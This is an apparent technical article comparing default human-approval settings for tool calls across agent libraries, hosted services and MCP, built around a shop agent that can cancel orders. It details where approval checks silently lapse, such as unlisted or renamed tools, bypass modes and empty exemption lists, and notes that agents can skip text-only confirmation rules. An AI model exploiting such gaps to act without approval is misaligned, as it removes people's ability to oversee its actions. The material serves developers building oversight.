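# Default Approval Settings in Agent Frameworks, SDKs and Tool Protocols

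## How a model's request becomes an action

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by using tools. A tool is a function, command or outside service that the model can request, such as a database query or a program that sends email. Some developers write the whole agent themselves. Many build on a library such as LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit), or rent an agent that a vendor runs on its own machines. They may also connect some tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. In all of these cases, the default approval setting determines what happens when the model requests a tool and the developer hasn't specified whether a person must approve it first. The tool may run, the program may wait for a person's answer, or the call may fail.

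Approval is possible because a language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". When a tool would help, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also says that the model doesn't execute the function, and it makes that step the developer's responsibility. An ordinary program reads the request and either runs the tool or doesn't, so approval depends entirely on that program.

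### The agent loop

The program is a loop. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on moving agent skills between models, describes the usual form, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again until it has finished the task.

Take an online shop with a customer-support agent that has two tools. `look_up_order` reads an order from the shop's database, and `cancel_order` cancels one. (The second comes from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which uses a support agent as its sample.) In pseudocode the whole agent looks like this:

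```
tools = [look_up_order, cancel_order]
messages = [shop_instructions, customer_message]
repeat:
    reply = model(messages, tools)
    messages.add(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty: return reply.text
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        check_arguments(call)
        # approval would go here
        result = run(call.name, call.arguments)
        messages.add(result)
```

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel order 123. The program first sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions, and each tool's name, description and schema (a formal list of the tool's arguments and their types). The model does not receive the tools' code. It replies with a tool call, perhaps for `look_up_order` with the number 123. In Anthropic's interface, the reply also includes the stop reason `tool_use`, and the loop continues as long as the replies include it.

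Next, the program should check the arguments. Aalto University's course page *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* lists validation as a separate step between receiving a call and executing it. The five-step outline in OpenAI's *Function calling* has no such step, though OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema. Both approaches address only the form of the arguments. They can ensure that an order number is a whole number, but not that 123 is the order the customer meant.

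Then the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation with an identifier that ties it to the call, and sends everything back to the model. With the order's details now in the conversation, the model may reply with a call to `cancel_order`. The program repeats these steps, cancelling the order. The model's third reply is a message to the customer with no tool call, which ends the loop.

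The comment in the pseudocode marks the point between the request and the execution. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls this point the execution boundary and argues that it is the only place where anyone can enforce a rule on an agent. Approval is a person's decision at that point. The program pauses the run, shows the person the call, and resumes once they have allowed or rejected it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of security controls, finds that run-time approval is the only category that stops an agent so that a human can make a decision.

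Without the comment, the loop handles both tools identically, even though a mistaken look-up wastes a moment while a mistaken cancellation may lose a customer the order. The line that runs the tool uses the name only to find the right function, and nothing in the loop records that one function reads and the other writes. OpenAI's *Running agents*, which documents the Agents SDK, describes a similar loop in which the runner executes any tool calls the model produced and continues. For `cancel_order` to be treated differently, somebody has to write that down where the program will act on it.

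An approval rule is weaker than it looks when it is written only in the model's instructions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in a simulated shop, with tools for reading and changing orders and a written policy. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. But the rule that the customer must confirm a change first exists only as text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip the question and still get full marks, because the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), also keeps the rule as text in its retail policy, which tells the agent to list the details of the action and obtain an explicit yes.

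How often a model follows such an instruction has to be measured. GPT-4o, among the best models of 2024, completed about 61% of the original retail tasks on a single try and had roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task on eight tries out of eight. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an instruction still only makes the model more likely to ask for approval, and no code blocks the call if it doesn't.

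### Four layers that can hold a default

A developer who writes the loop by hand also writes the line that runs the tool, and so at least sees it. Most problems with defaults begin when that line is in someone else's code.

A model's request can move to four places, the lowest of which is the protocol layer. MCP specifies how an application's MCP client learns which tools a separate program, the MCP server, offers, and how the client calls them. A client may or may not show the call to a person for approval before sending it.

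The library sits above the protocol, supplies the loop and runs inside the developer's own program. Google's page tells developers that execution is their job, but it also describes a feature of the Python SDK that accepts ordinary Python functions, calls them whenever the model requests them, and returns only the final text, unless the developer disables it. The same page advises developers to validate a call with the user before executing it if the consequences are significant, such as placing an order. To follow that advice, a developer has to turn off automatic calling or have the function itself ask the user for confirmation. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes similar behaviour in the Claude Agent SDK, a library that packages the loop from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The SDK runs the tools and feeds the results back "without yielding control back to your code",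 although the developer can install hooks, code that intercepts a call before it runs.

A hosted agent service runs the loop itself. With OpenAI's *Agents API*, OpenAI manages the session and the orchestration, and the developer's application supplies tools and receives events. But the vendor's default doesn't govern everything. According to OpenAI's *Functions*, when the agent calls one of the developer's functions, the session emits a required action with the function's name and arguments, and the agent continues only after the developer's code returns a result. The shop's `cancel_order` would still run on the shop's side, and the shop could ask someone for approval first. Similarly, in Anthropic's hosted service, *Permission policies* apply to tools that run on Anthropic's servers but not to custom tools, because the application executes those.

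Some tools, such as web search, run on the model vendor's servers even when the developer has written the loop. Anthropic notes that such a call has usually finished by the time the application sees it. An approval step in the developer's loop therefore comes too late for these tools. For each tool, the relevant default is that of the layer that runs it.

The last layer is the finished product, whose maker chooses the settings a user starts with. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a mode where it edits files and runs routine commands inside the user's project and asks before going further. A product can also have defaults set by someone other than its maker. According to Docker's *Permissions*, which covers its software for running agents, an agent's author can set a safety level that applies only if the user has expressed no preference. If the author chose `autonomous`,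 a new session then runs every tool call without a prompt, even though the user may have pulled the agent from a web address without reading its configuration.

### Run, ask and deny by default

In a system that runs by default, a tool call executes without approval unless the developer requires it. The AI SDK, a TypeScript library for building AI applications, works this way. Its *Tool Approvals* guide explains that a tool with an `execute` function runs automatically when the model calls it, and that developers can require approval for the tools they choose. If a shop built its agent on this library and did not require approval for cancellations, the agent would cancel orders without approval.

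In a system that asks for approval by default, a tool call waits for a person's answer unless the developer has waived the requirement. Anthropic's hosted service pauses the session this way for tools from MCP servers, but by default it runs its own built-in tools without confirmation.

Under deny by default, a tool call that needs approval fails unless a rule or person allows it. Anthropic explains that in the Claude Agent SDK's default mode, such a call runs only if the developer has supplied something that approves it, such as a rule that names the tool or a callback, which is a function the developer writes and the SDK runs to check for approval. Reading a file inside the working directory needs no approval, so it runs without any such rule or callback. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it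 could not proceed. When nobody is available to approve a call, an agent that denies by default is refused at once and continues without the tool, whereas one that asks by default waits for an answer.

Once a tool call arrives, the program has to handle it in one of these three ways. If the developer's code does not specify which, the library's default applies, and the developer may never have looked it up. The two libraries above treat a missing decision in opposite ways. In the Claude Agent SDK, as Anthropic puts it, "no callback means deny". In the AI SDK, an approval rule that returns nothing counts as "not applicable", and the tool runs. In the guide's payment example, the rule refuses anyone who is not an administrator, requires approval for amounts above 1,000 and otherwise returns nothing, so an administrator's smaller payments go through. If the shop's code does not mention approval,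 someone reading only that code cannot tell whether the agent can cancel orders.

### Tool limits, sandboxes and guardrails

Documentation often presents approval alongside other ways developers can restrain an agent. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture on coding agents, reduces every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch, and when it has to ask, which is where approval belongs.

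Removing a tool from an agent's list is different from requiring approval to use it. If a shop takes `cancel_order` off the list, its agent cannot cancel orders, even with a person's consent. The name `allowed_tools` can refer to either kind of control. In OpenAI's interface, it restricts the model to a subset of its tools. In the Claude Agent SDK, an option with the same name approves the listed tools in advance. Anthropic warns that unlisted tools stay available, and calls to them go through the usual permission checks. A developer who assumed the SDK's option worked like OpenAI's would think that leaving `cancel_order` off the list made it unavailable, when calls to it would only need approval. In the SDK's most permissive mode, `bypassPermissions`, those calls would run.

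A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a running program can reach. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists files, network traffic, processes and computing resources among the things a sandbox constrains, and leaves it to approval policies to determine when a person must authorise an action. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page for Codex describes the two as separate settings, so a user can leave the sandbox on and set approval to `never`. Sandboxes reduce the need for approval in coding work. OpenAI argues that an agent confined to one project need not ask about every low-risk command. A sandbox would do little for the shop, because `cancel_order` has to reach the order system to work, and a sandbox that allows this would let through mistaken cancellations too.

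Guardrails are automatic checks on what goes into the model, what comes out, or what passes to and from a tool. A guardrail on `cancel_order` could reject any call for an order that belongs to another customer or has already shipped, without making anyone wait. It would not help when a customer wrote "forget about the order" and may have meant only to end the conversation. OpenAI recommends guardrails for checking a tool's arguments and results, and approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands.

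Some systems use automated review, in which a second model replaces the person at the approval point and decides whether the call may run. Anthropic's hosted service offers this as `auto`, though none of its toolsets uses it by default. The code around an approval step can also remove the person without using a second model. In OpenAI's sample, `cancel_order` is flagged `needs_approval=True`, so the run pauses, but the next lines print the name of the pending call and approve it. The sample is meant to show the mechanics, and developers have to add the human decision themselves. If they copied the code unchanged, it would approve the call without asking anyone.

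## Libraries that run tools unless the developer requires approval

Most common agent libraries run tools without approval by default. Nearly all of them let the developer require a person's approval for a call, usually by setting one argument or adding an entry to a list. Where the developer writes that setting determines whether approval is required after somebody adds a tool, renames one or gives it to another agent.

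### LangChain: a map of tool names

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models, and its agent loop has no approval step of its own. LangChain supplies the step as middleware, which is code that a developer inserts into the loop to inspect or change what passes through. Until the developer adds `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` to the agent, tool calls simply run. A first version of the shop's agent might look like this:

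```python
agent = create_agent(
    model,
    tools=[look_up_order, cancel_order],
)
```

This agent cancels orders without approval. To prevent that, the developer adds the middleware and gives it a map, `interrupt_on`, from tool names to approval settings:

```python
agent = create_agent(
    model,
    tools=[look_up_order, cancel_order],
    middleware=[
        HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={"cancel_order": True}),
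    ],
    checkpointer=checkpointer,  # stores the paused run
)
```

A call to `cancel_order` now pauses the run until someone answers. `look_up_order` still runs immediately because the map has no entry for it. LangChain's class reference page, *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, stated this rule in November 2026: "If a tool doesn't have an entry, it's auto-approved by default."

A developer can therefore leave out approval either by never adding the middleware or by adding it and omitting a tool from the map. The second omission is harder to notice because the code still contains a class with "human in the loop" in its name, so a colleague may conclude that a person supervises the agent. Suppose the shop later lets the agent issue refunds. A developer writes `refund_order`, adds it to `tools` and tests it. Nothing makes them add it to the map as well, and if they don't, the agent will still pause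 for cancellations but issue refunds without approval.

Renaming a tool can remove its approval requirement. LangChain takes a tool's name from the Python function unless the developer supplies another, so a developer who renames the function `cancel_order` to `cancel_customer_order` also renames the tool. The approval map still lists the old name and has no entry for the new one, so cancellations that used to wait for a person now run without approval. LangChain's documentation describes no warning for an entry that matches no tool. Without a test that checks for the pause, the shop would probably learn about the problem from a customer.

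With tools from an MCP server, the change may happen outside the shop's code, because the server's operator picks the tool names. If a delivery company offers the shop a server with a `track_parcel` tool and later adds `redirect_parcel`, an agent that loads the server's tool list at startup will pick up the new tool, but the shop's map will have no entry for it.

The map also accepts `False`, which has the same effect as no entry. It is still worth writing, because `"look_up_order": False` shows that somebody considered the tool and exempted it, whereas a missing entry could be a decision or an oversight. A developer can go further and build the map from the tool list:

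```python
NO_APPROVAL = {"look_up_order"}
interrupt_on = {t.name: t.name not in NO_APPROVAL for t in tools}
```

With these two lines, the agent asks for approval by default. A new tool needs approval until somebody adds it to `NO_APPROVAL`, and `cancel_order` still needs approval if it is renamed. LangChain's default is therefore easy to reverse, but only for developers who have already thought about the problem, and they were the least likely to let a tool run without approval by accident.

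Since version 1.3.3, a map entry can contain a `when` function for tools that need approval only some of the time. The function receives the tool call and returns `True` to pause or `False` to let the call run. The shop could use it to require approval only for orders above €200. LangChain runs the function again when the agent resumes, and it has to give the same answer both times. If it returns `False` on resuming, LangChain warns, "the tool runs and the reviewer's answer is ignored, even a reject". For example, if the shop required approval only outside office hours, a cancellation could arrive at 8:55 and pause, and a manager could reject it at 9:05. The agent would cancel the order anyway, because by then the function would return `False`. A condition that depends only on the call's arguments avoids this, as long as nobody edits the condition while a call is waiting.

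### OpenAI Agents SDK: a flag on each tool

The OpenAI Agents SDK runs a tool without approval unless the developer sets `needs_approval=True` on that tool (`needsApproval: true` in TypeScript), as in OpenAI's `cancel_order` sample. *Tools*, an April 2026 copy of the SDK's Python reference with its source code, shows that the field defaults to `False` in the `FunctionTool` class.

Because the flag is part of the tool's definition, developers can rename the function and keep the flag, and agents that share the tool also share it. A new `refund_order` still runs without approval, as it would in LangChain, unless its author adds the argument. But anyone writing or reviewing the tool can see the omission in its definition, without checking a map that may be in another file.

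OpenAI kept the same default for tools that can do much more damage than one function in a shop. `ShellTool` lets the model run commands on a computer, and `ApplyPatchTool` lets it edit files. According to *Tools*, `needs_approval` defaults to `False` for both. `ShellTool` runs in local mode unless the developer chooses another environment. In local mode, it passes the model's commands to an executor, a function that the developer has to supply. If the executor hands them straight to the operating system, the model can run any command that the program's account permits without a person's approval. An older class, `LocalShellTool`, which OpenAI intends to deprecate, has no approval setting.

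When the shell runs in a container that OpenAI hosts, the SDK raises an error if the developer sets `needs_approval`, because the hosted version does not support it. This is better than silently ignoring the setting, since the developer learns immediately that nobody will approve those commands. The classes for web search, file search, image generation and the code interpreter have no approval field either.

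OpenAI makes both the Agents SDK and Codex, but Codex asks before it goes beyond the user's project. Codex also has an automated reviewer. OpenAI warns that applications built on the Agents SDK don't inherit it, so developers have to add their own review and enforcement.

#### Conditions on a call

`needs_approval` also accepts a function that decides whether each call needs approval. The function receives the run's context, the arguments and the call's identifier. In an example from OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of the SDK's approval guide, a support agent can send email, and the function checks only the subject line. If the subject line contains the word "refund", the function returns `True` and the run pauses.

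The example is meant to show the syntax, but it also shows how such rules tend to go wrong. If the agent writes "Your money is on its way" as the subject and promises a refund in the body, the function returns `False` and the email goes out without approval. A rule that lists the dangerous cases lets through every case its author didn't think of. The developer could instead list the harmless cases, for instance by returning `False` only for a standard delivery notice. The library supports both approaches equally well, though its samples list the dangerous cases.

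#### Agents as tools

A developer can also use the `as_tool` method to give one agent to another as a tool. The shop might have a general support agent that passes order problems to a specialist, and only the specialist has `cancel_order`. `as_tool` takes its own `needs_approval` argument, which controls whether the general agent needs approval to call the specialist.

That approval comes too early to protect an order, because the specialist has not started and nobody knows yet whether it will look up an order or cancel one. If the person agrees and `cancel_order` has no flag of its own, the cancellation runs without further approval. It works better to let the specialist start freely and put the flag on `cancel_order`, which pauses the whole run when the specialist requests a cancellation. OpenAI's guide explains that approvals from inside a nested agent appear on the outer run, so the shop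 can handle them alongside all its other approvals. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* notes that since version 0.9.0 the SDK has typed the result of `as_tool` as a `FunctionTool`, the class whose approval flag is `False` unless the developer changes it.

#### MCP servers that the developer connects

For tools from MCP servers, the developer sets `require_approval` on the server connection. OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* (Japanese edition, May 2026) lists the accepted forms. The developer can use `"always"` or `"never"` for the whole server, or the equivalent `True` or `False`. They can also supply a map from tool names to either value, or group the names under "always" and "never". None of these forms takes a function, so the developer can't make approval depend on a tool call's arguments with this setting.

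OpenAI describes `require_approval` as an option that switches on an approval policy, but doesn't state in the guide what happens without it. The source code in *Agents*, a copy of the reference for the agent class, makes it fairly clear that tools run without approval by default. The SDK fetches the tools of connected servers as function tools, which run unless the approval flag is on. OpenAI's sample also suggests this default. It connects a file system server and requires approval only for `delete_file`, which would make little sense if the other tools already required it.

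That sample has the same weakness as LangChain's map. It requires approval for `delete_file` by name, so the rule won't cover `delete_folder` if the server's operator adds it. Setting `"always"` for the whole server would cover it, but would also require approval for every file the agent reads. For OpenAI's hosted MCP tool, whose calls come from OpenAI's own servers, the API requires approval by default.

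### Approval arrived eleven months after launch

For most of its first year, the Python version of the Agents SDK had no general approval setting. OpenAI (2026) lists the first release, version 0.0.1, on 4 March 2025 and two more on 11 March, the day of the public launch. Version 0.8.0 added built-in approval on 5 February 2026, after 52 earlier releases. The release notes, *openai-agents 0.8.0*, link the feature to item 636 in the project's public tracker. The numbering had passed 2,400 by then, so the request was probably old.

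Before February 2026, a developer who wanted a person to approve a tool call had to build that step, for example by putting the question inside the tool's own function. Code from those eleven months can't contain `needs_approval`, and upgrading the library does not add it. An agent that cancelled orders without asking on version 0.7.0 keeps doing so on a later version until somebody edits the tool.

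This history also helps to explain the default, because by early 2026 many programs already depended on tools that ran immediately. If OpenAI had made approval the default in 0.8.0, those programs would have paused at their first tool call with no code to answer the request. The release notes list two changes in behaviour that might require developers to adapt their programs, one about threads and the other about failed MCP calls, and neither involves approval. According to a comment in the source code, the maintainers placed the new field after older ones so that programs written for version 0.7.0 would still construct their tools correctly.

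Compatibility can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI has changed other defaults between versions. In 0.7.0, it turned off the nesting of conversation history in handoffs between agents, and told anyone who relied on it to turn it back on. The changelog lists no change to the approval default up to version 0.13.0, from March 2026. The newest version at the end of November 2026 was 0.26.0. OpenAI's guide from that month still sets `needs_approval=True` to make its sample pause, which would be redundant if tools required approval by default.

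### How other libraries state the default

Documentation usually states the default, but some vendors make it much easier to find than others. The guide to Vercel's AI SDK states it in the first sentence. The library's `toolApproval` setting accepts either a map of tool names, much like LangChain's, or a single function that decides for all tools. With a function, the shop can return `'user-approval'` for everything except `look_up_order`, so any tool added later will also need approval. The guide's example function requires approval only for `deleteFile` and for dynamic tools, whose input types the developer did not know in advance.

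Microsoft's advice conflicts with its default. In the Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for Python and .NET, Python tools have an `approval_mode` setting that can be `"always_require"` or `"never_require"`. Mintlify's *Tools API Reference* gives `"never_require"` as the default. But according to a comment in the sample code of Microsoft's *Använda funktionsverktyg med godkännanden med människa i loopen*, the Swedish edition of the approval tutorial from February 2026, the sample uses `"never_require"` only to keep the code short, and developers should use `"always_require"` in production. This can hardly work as a general rule, because the sample tool looks up the weather and few developers will want a person to approve every forecast.

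In .NET, the developer wraps a function in the `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` class to require approval, and a function without the wrapper runs without approval. Microsoft says the framework's own client handles approval, so approval works with any model provider as long as the tools run locally.

Pydantic AI, a Python library from the makers of the Pydantic data-checking package, runs tools without approval unless the developer requires it. Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* describes an agent with a `delete_file` tool that has `requires_approval=True`, and an `update_file` tool that lacks this argument but asks for approval when the file is `.env`, which typically holds passwords. The user tells the agent to delete one file, write a greeting to `README.md` and clear `.env`. When the model requests all three actions at once, the program overwrites `README.md` immediately, then stops and returns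 the other two calls for approval. The sample's code refuses the deletion and approves the change to `.env`. In the next run, the agent creates a backup file without approval, because `.env` is the only file name that `update_file` protects.

The condition on `.env` is inside the tool. The function checks the file name and, if the call hasn't been approved yet, raises an `ApprovalRequired` exception, which turns the call into an approval request. This gives the developer a lot of freedom, since the check can use anything the function has access to, including the conversation so far. But the tool has already started running when it raises the exception. If a shop's `cancel_order` emailed the customer before checking the order's value, the email would go out before anyone had approved the cancellation. The developer has to put the check before every side effect, because the library can't enforce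 that order.

In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), developers can set a similar condition outside the tool with the `require_confirmation` argument, which Google introduced in 2025. It accepts `True` or a function that checks the call's arguments, so the shop could ask for confirmation only when a refund exceeds some amount. The argument defaults to `False`, so an ordinary Python function in the agent's tool list runs without confirmation unless the developer requires it.

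### What a setting covers

Even when a developer has turned approval on, the setting may cover less than its name suggests. In Letta, a platform for agents that keep a memory between conversations, a developer can mark a tool with `default_requires_approval`, and Letta copies that value to an agent when the tool is added to it. Suppose the shop runs twenty support agents and marks `cancel_order` after one of them cancels the wrong order. Agents created from then on will need approval to use the tool, but, as Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* warns, the twenty that already have it will not, so the shop has to change the setting on each of them separately.

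The code sample directly below that warning marks an existing tool as requiring approval, with the comment "All agents using this tool will require approval". This is true of the new agent the sample creates next, but not of older agents. Letta's setting applies only to tools that run on its server, since a tool in the developer's own program runs only when that program runs it.

In the AI SDK, tools that belong to a subagent (an agent that works on part of a task for another agent) cannot use `toolApproval`. If the shop moved `cancel_order` from its main agent to a subagent, the tool would lose its approval requirement, and the shop would have to protect cancellations some other way. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the flag would still work after the same move.

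In the 2025 versions of CrewAI, a library for teams of agents, a developer who wanted a person to approve tool calls had to write a hook that ran before each call and blocked it if the person said no. The hook could also inspect the call's arguments. Developers could separately set `human_input=True` on a task (it was off by default) to have a person review the agent's answer at the end. The agent had already run its tools by then, so the reviewer could ask for a better-worded reply about a cancellation but couldn't stop the cancellation.

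A developer can also remove the flag and leave the code that relies on it unchanged. In TanStack AI, a TypeScript library, developers write a tool's definition and its implementation separately. In TanStack's *Tool Approval Flow*, the definition of `send_email` has `needsApproval: true`, and the implementation has a comment that it only executes if approved. If somebody removed the flag from the definition, the implementation would still work, but the comment would be false. Pydantic similarly tells developers that inside a function with `requires_approval=True` they can assume that somebody has approved the call, an assumption that holds as long as the argument stays in place.

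Some tool authors set a stricter default than the library does. According to the AI SDK's documentation, a companion package called Chat SDK provides ready-made tools for chat platforms and marks those that write something as needing approval. It also marks `getUser`, which only reads, presumably because it returns personal data. Developers can override these settings with `toolApproval`, but otherwise the agent asks before running the marked tools, even though the AI SDK runs tools without approval by default. Letting tool authors set the default seems sensible, because they usually know better than a general library's authors whether a tool can do harm.

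The table compares the settings. "Off" means that the tool runs if the developer leaves the setting out.

| Library | Setting | Default | Unit it applies to | Condition on arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `interrupt_on`, in `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` | No middleware; once added, unlisted tools run | Tool name, within one agent | Yes, with `when` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, own tools | `needs_approval` | Off | Function, shell or patch tool | Yes, with a function |
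| OpenAI Agents SDK, agents as tools | `needs_approval` in `as_tool` | Off | The call to the other agent | Yes, with a function |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, connected MCP servers | `require_approval` | Off, judging by the source code | Whole server or named tools | No |
| AI SDK | `toolApproval` | Off | One tool, or all tools of an agent | Yes, with a function |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `approval_mode`; in .NET, a wrapper | Off (`"never_require"`) | Function | Not in the setting itself |
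| Pydantic AI | `requires_approval` | Off | Tool; a wrapper covers a whole toolset | Yes, with an exception inside the tool |
| Google ADK | `require_confirmation` | Off | Tool | Yes, with a function |
| CrewAI | `human_input` | Off | Result of a task, after its tools have run | No; a separate hook can check them |
| Letta | `default_requires_approval` | Off | Tool, copied to each agent that receives it | None documented |
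| TanStack AI | `needsApproval` | Off | Tool definition | None documented |

### Older settings

Not all earlier libraries ran tools without approval by default. In a typical program built with AutoGen, which Microsoft researchers released in 2023, an assistant agent wrote code and a second agent, the user proxy, executed it. The proxy's `human_input_mode` setting could be `ALWAYS`, `TERMINATE` or `NEVER`, and the default was `ALWAYS`. With this default, the program stopped each time a message arrived so that the user could read any code and type a reply. If the user pressed Enter without typing anything, the proxy ran the code.

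However, the setting applied to each turn in the conversation, so the user had to respond to harmless messages as well as risky ones, and pressing Enter once could approve several pieces of code. Microsoft dropped the setting when it rewrote AutoGen in early 2025. Later that year it introduced AutoGen's successor, the Agent Framework, where approval is set for each function. This is more precise and spares users many unnecessary prompts. But if a developer moves from the old user proxy to the new framework and configures nothing, their program no longer stops before running code.

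LangChain has made no such reversal. Its earlier shell tool had an option, `ask_human_input`, that printed each command in the terminal and waited for a yes or no. The option was off by default and applied only to that tool. LangChain 1.0, released in October 2025, added the middleware, which can hold any tool for approval and let a person respond from outside the terminal. Shell commands still run without approval unless the developer lists them.

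## Services and SDKs that ask or refuse by default

A smaller group of products asks for approval or refuses the call by default. The clearest cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also let some tools run without approval by default, and Anthropic uses both defaults within a single product.

### Remote MCP servers in OpenAI's Responses API

The Responses API is OpenAI's general interface for sending requests to its models. A developer can add a remote MCP server to a request by giving its web address. OpenAI then fetches the server's list of tools. When the model requests one, OpenAI calls the server and puts the output into the model's context without involving the developer's program.

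By default, OpenAI requests approval before it shares any data with the server. The API returns an approval request that shows the tool and its arguments, and OpenAI makes the call only after the program sends back an approval. Each approval covers one call. If the shop connected its delivery company's server and kept this default, it would have to approve every look-up with `track_parcel` as well as every change of address with `redirect_parcel`.

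OpenAI says it set this default because of the data that tool calls can send to a server. The server's operator writes the tool definitions and so decides what information each tool requests. Suppose the delivery company added a `customer_phone` argument to `track_parcel`. If the number appeared in the conversation, the model would probably fill it in, and the shop would give the delivery company a customer's phone number just by tracking a parcel. A person who saw the arguments first could refuse the call. OpenAI also warns that servers may unexpectedly change a tool's behavior.

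This concern applies to tools that only read, and the default makes no exception for them. It even covers OpenAI's own connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Gmail and Dropbox. Every connector tool that OpenAI lists searches, lists or fetches something, and none sends or deletes anything. (OpenAI has deprecated connectors for models released after 1 September 2026.)

The developer changes the default with `require_approval`. The value `"never"`, which OpenAI's own quickstart uses, waives approval for the whole server. The developer can also exempt particular tools:

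```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "courier",
  "server_url": "https://courier.example/mcp",
  "require_approval": {
    "never": {"tool_names": ["track_parcel"]}
  }
}
```

With this setting, parcel tracking runs immediately and everything else on the server waits for approval. If the delivery company adds a tool or renames one, the new name isn't on the list, so calls to it wait too. With LangChain's map, by contrast, unlisted tools run without approval.

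A separate setting, `allowed_tools`, limits which of the server's tools OpenAI imports. A shop that only wants to track parcels could import `track_parcel` alone and waive approval for the server. The model would then never see a newly added `redirect_parcel`. The shop would still be exposed if the server's operator changed `track_parcel` itself, which is why OpenAI suggests waiving approval only for servers the developer has come to trust. OpenAI mentions lower latency as the benefit of waiving approval.

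### When the exemption list is empty

With the per-tool form, an empty list of exempt tools may turn off approval requests altogether, and developers can easily pass an empty list by accident. A developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Response API*, describes a program that builds the list in code and passes it to `require_approval`. The developer expected every call to need approval when the list was empty, but the API stopped requesting approval.

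If the report is right, a shop could turn off approval while trying to tighten it. Suppose `track_parcel` is the only exempt tool, and the shop removes it from the list after discovering that it now requests phone numbers. The list would then be empty, and all calls to the delivery company would run without approval, including `redirect_parcel`. The cause is probably a common programming mistake, treating an empty filter as if it matched everything, but the post doesn't establish this. The developer also saw odd results when combining `never` and `always` lists, but didn't test that further.

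It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The company's guide doesn't explain how the API treats an empty list, and the entries from June to early November 2026 in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) mention no change to the approval filter. The developer's workaround costs one line and is harmless if the API now behaves correctly:

```python
require_approval = {"never": {"tool_names": exempt}} if exempt else "always"
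```

One forum post is weak evidence of how the API behaves in general, but a developer can check in a few minutes by connecting a harmless server with an empty list and seeing whether the API returns an approval request.

### Two defaults in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted agent service. It has built-in tools, including `bash`, which runs shell commands, and it can connect to MCP servers. The built-in tools default to the policy `always_allow`, which the developer can change, and tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`.

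Anthropic says the stricter default ensures that tools newly added to an MCP server do not run without approval. If the shop sets `always_allow` only for `track_parcel`, the other tools keep the server's default, so a newly added `redirect_parcel` will wait for approval. If the shop instead makes `always_allow` the default for the whole server, new tools can run as soon as they are added, as they would in most libraries.

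Anthropic doesn't explain why it allows the built-in tools. Two likely reasons are that an agent can do little unattended work if it has to stop before every command, and that the commands run inside the session's own environment. A mistaken `bash` command could delete reports the agent had just written, but it couldn't cancel a customer's order unless the shop had given the environment access to the order system.

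Custom tools fall outside these policies, so the default for `cancel_order` depends on how the shop connects it:

- As a custom tool, `cancel_order` has no policy. The shop's code receives the call and runs it or asks somebody first.
- On an MCP server that the shop operates, the same function waits for approval by default.
- If the shop installs a command-line program for its order system in the agent's environment, along with a password, the agent can cancel orders through `bash` without approval.

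The cancellation does the same harm in all three cases, and the shop wrote the code each time. A developer who chooses one of these routes for convenience also chooses a level of supervision, perhaps without noticing.

A change to tool settings applies only to sessions created afterwards. If the shop set `bash` to `always_ask` after an incident, an agent already at work could keep running commands without approval until the shop ended its session.

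These defaults apply when a developer writes the configuration by hand. New agents created in the Claude Console, Anthropic's web interface, default to automated review instead (the `auto` policy), and the setup assistant in Claude Code has also used that default since 4 November 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog. Two developers who accept every default could therefore end up with differently supervised agents.

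### Six steps in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK refuses calls that need approval and haven't received it. Anthropic describes six steps that the SDK goes through for each tool call, in this order:

1. The SDK runs the developer's hooks. A hook can deny the call outright. If it returns "allow" instead, the SDK still checks the deny and ask rules.
2. The SDK checks the deny rules, which come from `disallowed_tools` or a settings file. A match ends the matter, even if a hook allowed the call.
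3. The SDK checks the ask rules in the settings files. A match sends the call to `canUseTool`, the developer's approval callback.
4. The SDK applies the permission mode. The mode `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that gets this far, and `acceptEdits` approves file edits and some file commands inside the working directory. The mode called `default` passes the call on.
5. The SDK checks the allow rules, from `allowed_tools` and the settings files, and runs the call if one matches. Calls that need no approval, such as reading a file in the working directory or running a read-only shell command, also go ahead here.
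6. The SDK calls `canUseTool`, if the developer has supplied it, and follows its answer. In `default` mode, the SDK refuses the call if there is no callback or other means of approval.

Suppose the shop's two tools come from an MCP server named `shop`, and the developer has configured nothing else. The model requests `cancel_order`. No hook or deny rule blocks the call, and no ask rule matches it. The mode is `default`, so the call continues, but no allow rule matches the tool and there is no callback. The SDK refuses the call and returns the refusal to the model.

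`look_up_order` fails in the same way, so the agent is useless until the developer approves something. The developer will discover this in the first test. If a LangChain developer forgets the approval map, however, the first test succeeds, and the mistake may not show until the agent cancels the wrong order.

A more useful configuration approves look-ups in advance and leaves cancellations to the callback. In TypeScript, it looks like this:

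```typescript
options: {
  mcpServers: { shop: shopServer },
  allowedTools: ["mcp__shop__look_up_order"],
  canUseTool: checkCancellation,
}
```

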